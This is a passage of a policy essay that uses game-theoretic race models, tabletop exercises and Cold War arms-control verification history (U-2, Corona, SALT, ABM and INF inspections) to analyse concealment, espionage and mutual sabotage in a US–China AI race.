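The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. At zero, the winner is decided by chance, and as $m$ grows, luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology.

The winner then deploys the technology. It works with probability $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity. If enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. State 1 therefore chooses its safety level to maximise

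$$s_1P_1+(1-\eta)s_2P_2.$$

A state that puts more into safety gains more from winning the race but is less likely to win it. The paper solves this problem under three assumptions about information: neither state knows even its own capability, each state knows only its own, or both states know both. The third case could arise through espionage that neither state can prevent, or through deliberate displays of capability such as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

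### When it helps to know who is ahead

When states reveal their capabilities and discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they discover they are close, they cut corners to get ahead.

Both effects are easiest to see when luck plays no part. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the laggard could overtake only by accepting so much risk that it would gain nothing. If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of $x/(1+\eta)$, whatever its rival's capability is. The table applies these formulas to invented capabilities, with enmity set to 0.9.

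| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Disaster risk if both know both | Disaster risk if each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 89% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0% | 37% |

The percentages show that a leader that can't see its rival's progress takes the same risk whether the rival is close behind or far behind. They aren't forecasts.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, covers the case without luck, in which the best performer always wins. In that model, when enmity is high, the race is more dangerous if rivals know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only in decisive races. In their main numerical example, also with enmity at 0.9, mutual knowledge makes the race more dangerous when the decisiveness parameter $m$ is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

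Decisiveness matters so much because it determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. For two states that know they are exactly equal, the model gives a safety level of $2/(m\eta)$, again capped at 1.

| Decisiveness ($m$) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Disaster risk between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

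As luck matters more in deciding who wins the race, states that know they are equally capable quickly become careful, while states that know only their own capability do so more slowly. A weak state that suspects it is behind keeps cutting corners, and the larger role of luck gives it a better chance of winning and deploying something unsafe.

A race in which states don't know even their own capability is never riskier than one in which they do. A state with even odds of being ahead or behind can't tell whether rushing would help. Real governments usually know more than that about their own projects, so this is mainly a limiting case.

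The result is a problem for supporters of MAIM. They describe a race between hostile rivals only months apart, in which a small lead could become overwhelming. Those are roughly the conditions under which mutual knowledge encourages the most corner-cutting in the model. Supporters could reply that MAIM gives a state a way to stop a rival it can see, which the model does not. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that where agreements are possible, information can help each state make its restraint conditional on the other's. On this reading, visibility is most dangerous when states can neither make credible threats nor reach an agreement.

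The historical cases support the theory only modestly. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted that it was, and the United States rushed to build its own. That fits the model's prediction for a state that thinks it is weak. But under the model, a state that discovers it has a large lead should relax. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four, yet by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. The later build-up was a contest over numbers, which the model doesn't cover, but much of the earlier build-up was too.

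The space race fits better. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, then prioritised its own delayed satellite programme and launched four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

### Laggards with something to gain

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. In each round, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so one that is behind may catch up. A state that deploys can choose a more powerful version, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

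In this model a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. The laggard doesn't gamble if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance, and in those cases the shared risk would rise if it caught up. It does gamble when enmity is high and it is fairly capable, and then catching up would reduce the shared risk. Stafford and colleagues compare a laggard that gambles to a runner who is a little way behind near the end of a race and can win only by taking a short cut. Runners who are level have less reason to cheat, and those far behind give up.

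If China is months behind and would regard American superintelligence as a catastrophe, it could be this kind of capable, hostile laggard. Helping it catch up would then make it less tempted to be reckless, which gives some support to the view that stealable weights have a calming effect. The simpler model has the opposite result when the gap is public and luck plays no part, because narrowing the gap then always makes the leader less careful. The results probably differ partly because Stafford and colleagues let a laggard deploy early while the leader is still waiting for a safer version. How dangerous a laggard is therefore depends on whether it could win by deploying early and recklessly.

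### Applying the models to concealment and theft

A spy can both reveal the capability gap between rival states and close it, but the models treat these as separate changes. Concealment means that each state knows only its own capability, and theft raises the capability of the state that is behind.

Suppose that, as in the last row of the first table, both states know one has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.3. The disaster risk is then zero. If both conceal their progress, the risk rises to 37 per cent. If their progress stays visible but the laggard steals enough to reach 0.7, it rises to 44 per cent. A leader that is far ahead should therefore prevent theft while letting its rival see the lead. But if the laggard starts at 1.1, concealment cuts the risk from 89 to 37 per cent, and theft can close only a small gap.

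The risks of visibility and theft also depend on what drives AI progress. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what early nuclear history might teach about AI, argues that stealing abstract ideas would matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that existing techniques will produce transformative AI once models are large enough. Computing power would then largely predict the winner, so the race would be decisive and it would be dangerous for rivals to see that they were nearly tied. If progress instead needs new ideas, luck plays a larger part, visibility is safer and stolen ideas are worth more.

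Combining the essay with the race model in this way suggests that concealment and protection of research ideas are most useful in different circumstances. Concealment would help most if scaling drives progress, but computing power is the hardest thing to hide. Hiding a lab's position does the most harm when breakthroughs drive progress, which is also when protecting ideas would help most. Model weights are a partial exception, because a laggard with enough chips to run them would gain from stealing them in either case.

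The race models leave out a danger of concealment. In the Perry World House collection, Kreps argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is dangerous because it makes miscalculation more likely. The models also assume that both states can see each other or that neither can. A secret theft breaks that assumption because it leaves the thief well informed and the victim mistaken. If Arnold is right that Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, the United States may already be the less informed side. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying and voluntary disclosure to later work.

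### The Soviet theft of atomic secrets

Espionage helped the Soviet Union in the race to build the atomic bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium implosion bomb. The design was especially useful because the Western allies had cornered the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviet Union could make plutonium from poorer ore. The stolen information therefore weakened a Western strategy of controlling materials.

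The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American one, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because the scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he thinks it "surely saved much uncertainty". A design that arrived from two sources was less likely to be American disinformation.

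The essay argues that this certainty had consequences of its own. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He supported one in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the United States out, but it intervened anyway. If the essay is right, narrowing the gap made the weaker side bolder and contributed to a serious miscalculation. This is a single case with many other causes, but it is evidence against assuming that a lagging side will calm down once it catches up.

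Ted Hall, a young physicist on the project who spied for the Soviet Union, took the opposite view. In 1944 he said that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Decades later he suggested that the United States might have dropped the bomb on China around 1950 if its monopoly had lasted. Nobody can test that claim, but it closely resembles the argument that stealing AI models would preserve parity.

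The exposure of another atomic spy, Alan Nunn May, in 1946 may also have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. In the race models, more enmity never makes a race safer. The harm done when espionage is discovered may therefore outweigh the benefit of learning the truth about a rival's progress.

An open announcement can also teach a rival how to catch up. Days after Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The report left out the most technical secrets, but Soviet engineers used it as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve. Stalin chose to imitate the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. An AI lab that disclosed its position to reassure rivals could also show them which approach works, even if it kept its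 weights and code secret.

The case fits the race models badly in one respect, because they assume a single prize. After Hiroshima the Soviet leaders knew they were far behind, but they didn't give up. Coming second was still worth a great deal, because the Americans didn't use their four-year lead to prevent a Soviet bomb. Superintelligence would be a single prize only if the first country to build it could stop a second from doing so, as supporters of MAIM fear.

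The wartime race with Germany shows the harm that ignorance about a rival can do. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. But better information came too late to stop the project once it was under way. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

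The essay concludes that AI espionage would probably increase existential risk, because it narrows the leader's lead, gives rivals information about each other and increases enmity. This argument relies heavily on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, so the later finding that knowledge of rivals can make a less decisive race safer weakens part of it. A reader's comment adds that if secrecy worked, the leader wouldn't know it was leading, so it might cautiously assume that its rival was equally advanced and take as few safety precautions as possible.

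The essay also describes risks in the remedies. Secrecy tends to outlast the reason for it, and background checks can drive talent to rivals. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven spying allegations, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

### Sabotage in models and tabletop exercises

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. When they play only once, sabotage is each side's best move whatever the other does, even though cooperation would give the most growth. A state can gain by sabotaging a rival that holds back, and it falls behind if it holds back while its rival sabotages. MAIM, by contrast, requires states to hold sabotage in reserve and use it only if the other side crosses a line. To do so, a state must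 benefit from leaving a restrained rival alone, which is possible only if the game lasts more than one round and the state can recognise restraint.

A separate game-theory report from RAND examines the choice between accelerating AGI development and holding back. It finds that incentives favour acceleration until states can use common knowledge of the risks to coordinate. Knowing how dangerous the technology is differs from knowing who is ahead, so labs could share evidence that a training method is unsafe without revealing how close they are to AGI. Sharing that evidence might encourage caution even when mutual knowledge of capabilities would encourage haste.

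Tabletop exercises use human players instead of equations. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about AI and geopolitics, with 12 players who were former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator decided that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

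In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis observes that sabotage slowed AI development without halting it in the exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other in these exercises. He describes the result as stable, though he calls his experience "obviously a limited sample".

Even a larger sample would be weak evidence. If sabotage failed to stop AI in ten independent games, the true success rate under the same rules could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. More games would give a more precise estimate of success under those rules, but not of success in the real world. For example, a designer who assumes that a wrecked data centre takes three months to rebuild will see sabotage fail more often than one who assumes two years.

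The players' choices are better evidence. When teams turn to covert sabotage without a script, it suggests that informed people find it tempting in such a crisis. This counts a little against the claim that states would never dare to attack each other's AI projects. But players don't risk a real nuclear war and may act more boldly than a government would. The pattern of both sides sabotaging each other while continuing their own projects also doesn't support MAIM's main hope, because the threat of sabotage deterred neither side.

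The research organisation RAND has run such exercises on a larger scale. According to Girven, its team ran 52 two-hour sessions over a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, an average of roughly 13 players per session and six sessions per scenario.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these scenarios, Two Moonshots. A simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an acute crisis for the United States that also signals progress towards transformative AI. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response. In the race models, too, states behave more dangerously when they think that losing would be very bad for them. The exercise can't show whether reaching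 AGI first would bring an advantage, and because it centres on American decisions, it is less informative about how Chinese leaders would respond.

To test the effect of hardening directly, designers would need to run the same crisis several times with the same rules, changing only what each team could see of the other's project. If teams that saw less struck earlier, that would support the fear that concealment makes deterrence unstable. If they asked for inspections, that would support the hope that hardening leads to negotiation. The results would still depend on decisions that players had only two hours to make.

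## Spy planes, satellites and the agreement not to hide

The United States and the Soviet Union had to decide how much to show each other while facing the risk of nuclear war. In 1955 Soviet leaders refused to let American aircraft photograph their territory. By 1972 American satellites were already photographing it, and Soviet leaders signed a treaty that protected those satellites.

### From Open Skies to Corona

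On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and allow each other unlimited aerial reconnaissance. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, he wanted to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet military and to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament.

The leaders argued about the proposal afterwards at a buffet. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), a State Department record, Eisenhower tells Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agree that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answers that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against a surprise attack.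 He did not persuade them, and John Foster Dulles reported in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that Khrushchev, Zhukov and Molotov "reacted very negatively". In October the United States offered to extend the inspections to other countries, which would have included its own overseas bases, but a chronology hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, lists another refusal.

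The Soviet objection had substance, because a photograph that shows a base is peaceful can also help a bomber crew find it. Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret American paper from 1963, which concluded that Moscow's main worry about inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory might give the United States targets for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The offer was also less equal than it looked. In 1951 the CIA had estimated that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from whatever inspectors noticed incidentally, because Soviet society was so closed. Arnold describes a similar imbalance between American and Chinese AI labs, and Beijing might view an offer of equal access with the same suspicion.

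From July 1956 the CIA flew the U-2, a spy plane that cruised at about 70,000 feet, over Soviet territory without Soviet permission. Soviet radar tracked the flights and Moscow protested privately, but for almost four years Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach that height. Both governments managed to live with the spying until it became public. On 1 May 1960 a missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. Washington said it had lost a weather research plane, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks after the shootdown, and Eisenhower stopped the overflights.

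A replacement for the U-2 was almost ready. In 1958 the US Air Force abruptly cancelled a reconnaissance satellite it had acknowledged, according to *The Cold War Setting*, a history page from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The work continued secretly as Corona, which the CIA and the Air Force disguised as a scientific programme. Its satellites dropped their film in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. The first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

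Moscow objected to satellites at first too. In 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare spying from space unlawful, but it dropped the demand a year later, by which time it had its own reconnaissance satellites. It was also in a weak position to complain, since it had flown Sputnik over other countries without their permission.

### The missile gap

The CIA (1975) traced the missile gap controversy to an estimate that analysts wrote soon after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched two Sputniks in 1957. The analysts judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority". The CIA called the underlying problem "an information gap of major proportions". Spies, intercepted communications and photographs did not close that gap until late 1961.

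The CIA's earlier *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) is more defensive. It says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts much of the blame on the impression that Soviet rocketry made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had reasons to defend its own work, but the two accounts are compatible, because without good photographs a spectacular launch was some of the best evidence anyone had.

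The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960 drew on "an extensive re-examination" of all the available evidence on Soviet ICBM production and deployment, yet a year later analysts still disagreed by a factor of dozens. A memo of 6 September 1961, also published by the Office of the Historian, gives the range of opinion and includes a warning that the official figure was "probably too high". The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet long-range missiles gave a new figure later that month.

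| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|
| Range of views inside American intelligence, mid-1961 | "a few" to 125 |
| Official estimate for mid-1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

If the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report, the official estimate was at least twelve times the true number and the revised one was more than double it. The error was specific to ICBMs, since the same new information strongly supported the existing estimate of medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe.

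According to John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, the U-2 improved the estimates only somewhat, and they became credible only with Corona and other sources. This is probably because a plane photographs only a strip of land. One flight can find a launcher, but ruling out others means photographing nearly everywhere they could be. According to the volunteer-written Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, went through Corona photographs in early 1961 and found no launchers for the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, although these were large and easy to spot.

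Ignorance had helped to drive the American missile build-up, which was bad for both countries. But secrecy had also protected Khrushchev, because an enemy that knows it faces four launchers, and where they are, can consider destroying them before they fire. A country that is behind in AI might hide its position for the same reason, and regret it when its rival assumes the worst.

### The rules of 1972

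Satellites changed what the two countries could agree on. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials privately disliked their own proposal, because inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. But the officials also thought they needed inspectors to tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

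The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded with a similar idea and no inspectors. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, negotiators had put a lot of research into verification that needed no access to the other side's territory. They also changed the limits to cover launchers, meaning silos and submarines, because satellites could reliably detect these but not the missiles themselves.

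On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. Both contained the same rules on verification. Under the ABM Treaty, each side may use its own national technical means to verify compliance (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). Each side also promises "not to interfere" with the other's means and "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by them.

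The ban on concealment covers only deliberate measures that impede checks on the treaty's own limits. It also exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Neither side had to reveal anything about warheads, codes or war plans, and both went on guarding them as closely as before.

The 1972 treaty also didn't protect every way of watching. It covered national technical means used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", which included satellites but not a U-2 over Sverdlovsk or a spy in a missile factory. This seriously limits the treaty as a precedent for MAIM, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect much of the early monitoring of AI projects to come from espionage, and a hacker inside a lab's network is much more like a U-2 than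 a Corona satellite. An AI treaty copied from the 1972 one would protect satellites but still allow labs to remove hackers from their networks.

The American physicist Richard Garwin and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of accepting national technical means, such as spy satellites, and banning interference with them. They also point out that the treaty permitted only the items it listed. That made checking easier, since an analyst who found an unlisted defence did not have to work out what it was for.

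It was harder to settle what a site was for under the Interim Agreement, which banned new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a Heritage Foundation paper, lists new silos as the first alleged Soviet breach. Moscow said that they were launch control centres, and Washington later accepted this. Satellites had detected the silos but could not show their purpose. The two countries took such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the ABM Treaty set up to discuss ambiguous situations, unintended interference with satellites, and information that either side volunteered. Each side could therefore ask about a suspected breach before acting on it. MAIM has no comparable forum until rivals negotiate one.

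### Giving up defences

The ABM Treaty's main purpose was to limit defences against ballistic missiles. Each country promised not to defend its whole territory or build "a base for such a defense". The treaty originally let each side protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow and the United States kept its silo site, which it shut down in 1976. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

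Some rules were meant to expose a breach early. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence and would take years to build. The rule worked in 1983, when American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, long before it could be of use. But Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989, after years of argument, that it broke the treaty.

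The understanding that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, in which neither side fortifies its data centres, closely resembles this half of the treaty in form. Both arrangements limit defences so that a rival's threat stays effective. Both suit physical defences, since digging a data centre into a mountain is slow and visible, like building a radar. But the AI version is much vaguer and has nothing like the treaty's numbers, distances and directions. Even with precise wording, satellites couldn't detect better network security.

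The analogy between missile shields and data-centre defences fails because they protect against different things. A missile shield protects a country from retaliation, so it might tempt that country to attack first. Data-centre defences protect a project from the pre-emption that MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference between MAD and MAIM, but they do not say what it implies for a ban on defences.

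*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits, explains that Cold War strategists worried about weapons an enemy could destroy in a first strike, because in a crisis their owner faced a "use them or lose them" dilemma. It contrasts these with missile submarines, which posed no such dilemma. The 1972 agreements were broadly consistent with this view. They left cities exposed while letting each side defend one field of missiles, strengthen its silos and hide its submarines. MAIM, by contrast, would leave the AI project itself exposed, so a lab that expected an attack would have a reason to finish before it came.

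Vulnerability would also be harder to tolerate because it would be easier to exploit. No country could exploit America's lack of missile defences without risking its own destruction, but a rival could plant malicious code in a training run and deny it. The superpowers also gave up relatively little in 1972, because the missile defences of the time were costly and an attacker could overwhelm them. A lab that gave up good security would lose protection that works, including against criminals.

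Even the treaty is imperfect evidence that governments will choose to stay vulnerable. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating it, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew six months later, ending the treaty after three decades. Six months' notice was ample because a nationwide missile defence took many years to build, but it could be too short for a rival to respond in an AI race.

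### The quarrel over encrypted telemetry

The non-concealment rule left unclear how much a state could hide about a missile's design. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. The other side can record these signals, called telemetry. American analysts used Soviet telemetry to work out how heavy a missile was, how much it could carry and how many warheads it released. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry.

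Moscow could say that it was encrypting telemetry only to protect military secrets, which is what encryption is normally for. But SALT II, the treaty the two sides were negotiating, limited features that analysts learned about from telemetry. It allowed each country one new type of ICBM, and an existing type would count as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload changed by more than 5 per cent. A satellite photograph might show a missile's length but not its payload. In 1979 the Iranian revolution closed two American listening posts, which made the remaining signals more valuable.

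The compromise in SALT II let both sides encrypt telemetry, except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. Whether encryption was allowed therefore depended on what the hidden data would have shown, but the treaty did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. When Soviet officials asked which ones the Americans needed, the Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept and how they used it.

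The United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides said they would respect its limits. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty's encryption rule. The two countries didn't properly settle the issue until 1991, when START I banned most encryption of telemetry and required them to exchange recordings. By then they were also admitting each other's inspectors.

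A smaller dispute, over shelters at American missile silos, ended better. Crews had put up the shelters to keep out the weather while they worked, and Soviet officials complained that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The United States made the shelters smaller, and SALT II banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. The dispute could be settled even though the shelters had an innocent purpose, because everyone knew what they hid and the crews could work with smaller ones.

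The telemetry problem would be harder with AI labs. Encrypting training logs protects research ideas from thieves but may also hide an intelligence recursion. A rule modelled on SALT II would let a lab encrypt everything except the records needed to check the agreement, but it would work only if the agreement named those records. A government that was already reading some of them through a hacked account would be reluctant to say which ones it found useful. Missile telemetry was sent by radio, and anyone nearby could pick it up, so encryption took away access that the rival already had. A lab's logs stay on its own network, and a rule against concealing signals from satellites would not oblige the lab to send them out.

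### Counts and designs

The superpowers seem to have put up with being watched mainly because they could do little to prevent it, and because it showed how many weapons each side had without showing how to build them. The Soviet Union had some means of preventing it, though. It had tested an anti-satellite weapon by 1968, so by 1972 it could have interfered with some satellites, but it chose to promise that it wouldn't. It had its own satellites to lose, and it wanted to know about American forces too.

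The balance of power had also changed. Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by 1972 it had more ICBM launchers. A country with over a thousand launchers has less to fear from exposure than one with four, so it is hard to say how much of the change in Soviet attitudes was due to satellites. A country that is well behind in AI may be no more willing to be watched than Khrushchev was.

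With that caution, the facts about an AI project can be sorted in the same way. The pairings below are inferences.

| Fact about an AI project | Nearest Cold War case | Likely attitude to being watched |
|---|---|---|
| Number, size and power supply of large data centres | Missile silos | Tolerated, because the buildings are hard to hide and reveal little about methods |
| Number and type of chips inside | Missiles inside silos | Disputed, so limits may have to apply to the building instead |
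| Progress and purpose of a training run | Encrypted telemetry | Disputed, because the same records reveal both compliance and methods |
| Model weights and research ideas | Warhead designs | Refused |
| Whether AI systems are running the research | Number of warheads on a missile | Refused, unless a visible feature can stand in for it |

The 1972 rules would fit the first row with few changes. States could promise not to disguise large data centres or interfere with the satellites photographing them, while keeping their networks as secure as they liked. This favours claim B for that kind of fact, since protecting weights and ideas doesn't limit what a satellite can photograph. Whether satellite images show enough about a data centre is a separate question.

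MAIM's main red line falls in the last row, and the Cold War offers one way of dealing with it. No satellite could count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so SALT II treated every ICBM of a type that had been tested with multiple independently targetable warheads as if it carried them, even if a particular missile had only one. An AI agreement could likewise treat every data centre above a certain size as able to run an intelligence recursion, and limit or inspect it on that basis. The red line would then be close to the limit on computing power that Abecassis prefers, and would have the same drawbacks.

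## How inspectors were let in

Satellites could check the 1972 limits because missile silos are large and stay in one place. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile carried on a heavy truck that threatened Europe and Asia. An analyst who saw SS-20s in two photographs taken a week apart could not be sure whether they were the same missiles. Frank Carlucci, President Reagan's national security adviser, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) that satellites had verified SALT II fairly easily but that mobile missiles were much harder to verify. The United States did not know how many the Soviet Union might be hiding.

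Factories made this worse, because workers assembled missiles indoors and shipped them in sealed canisters. Satellites could photograph only the railway cars leaving a plant. Even the size of the existing force was disputed. The Soviet government declared about 650 SS-20s, and a press report filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) claimed that Carlucci, by then defence secretary, had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower its estimate.

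### A first step at Stockholm

By then the United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency. Soviet leaders first gave way in talks about troop exercises. Thirty-five states had been negotiating in Stockholm since January 1984 over ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. In August 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference that his government could agree to inspections (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*).

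The negotiators then argued about whose aircraft the inspectors would use. Western governments wanted planes from a neutral country such as Switzerland, and Soviet negotiators resisted. The choice mattered because whoever supplies and flies the plane has some control over what the inspectors see. The negotiators eventually left it to mutual agreement.

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required states to announce large military exercises in advance and publish a yearly calendar of them. States also had to invite observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops. A state that still had doubts could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. But the host could limit the team to four inspectors and keep them out of sensitive areas. It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. In 1987 the members carried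 out five inspections, one of them by the United States.

These terms revealed little, since an army on exercise is already in the open. They mattered more as a precedent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). A total ban is easier to check than a limit because a single missile is a violation, so inspectors do not need to know how many others there are.

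Verification began with each side giving the other a list of its missiles and launchers, their characteristics and where it kept them. Inspectors knew from the lists what they should find at each site, and a missile at an unlisted site was a violation in itself. Several kinds of inspection followed.

| Inspection | What inspectors did | Where and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compared missiles and launchers with the declared numbers | 130 Soviet and 31 American sites, including those in allied countries, within 60 days |
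| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | Agreed destruction sites |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site no longer held banned missiles | When the owner closed the site |
| Short-notice | Checked that no missiles had come back | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five more |
| Portal monitoring | Watched a factory's gates and perimeter day and night | One plant in each country for up to 13 years |

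For a short-notice visit, inspectors named the site only after landing, so the host had less than a day to clear it. But they could choose only from the listed sites, and could not search an unlisted forest where a Soviet commander might have hidden missiles.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, admitted this in a speech a week after the signing. He argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain their bases without American intelligence noticing. His standard was that the United States should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), this was much less demanding than the "foolproof" policing President Truman had called for in 1950. Nitze's standard would be harder to apply to superintelligence, because a hidden AI project might need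 no test flights or trained troops before it became dangerous.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, count as a Soviet violation of SALT II. A plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled both missiles and was still making the SS-25. It could in principle have kept making SS-20s and shipped them in SS-25 canisters.

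The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history, explains why the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart. Their first stages, canisters and railway cars were physically similar. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but inspectors relied on the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. A satellite could not measure that 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

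Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors weigh, measure and scan railway cars at the gate. An X-ray system called CargoScan measured the missile's second stage through the canister. Inspectors could also choose a missile eight times a year and have its canister opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (a hypothetical figure), eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a single disguised SS-20, but a 67 per cent chance of exposing at least one of ten. A few openings could therefore deter cheating on a scale large enough to matter.

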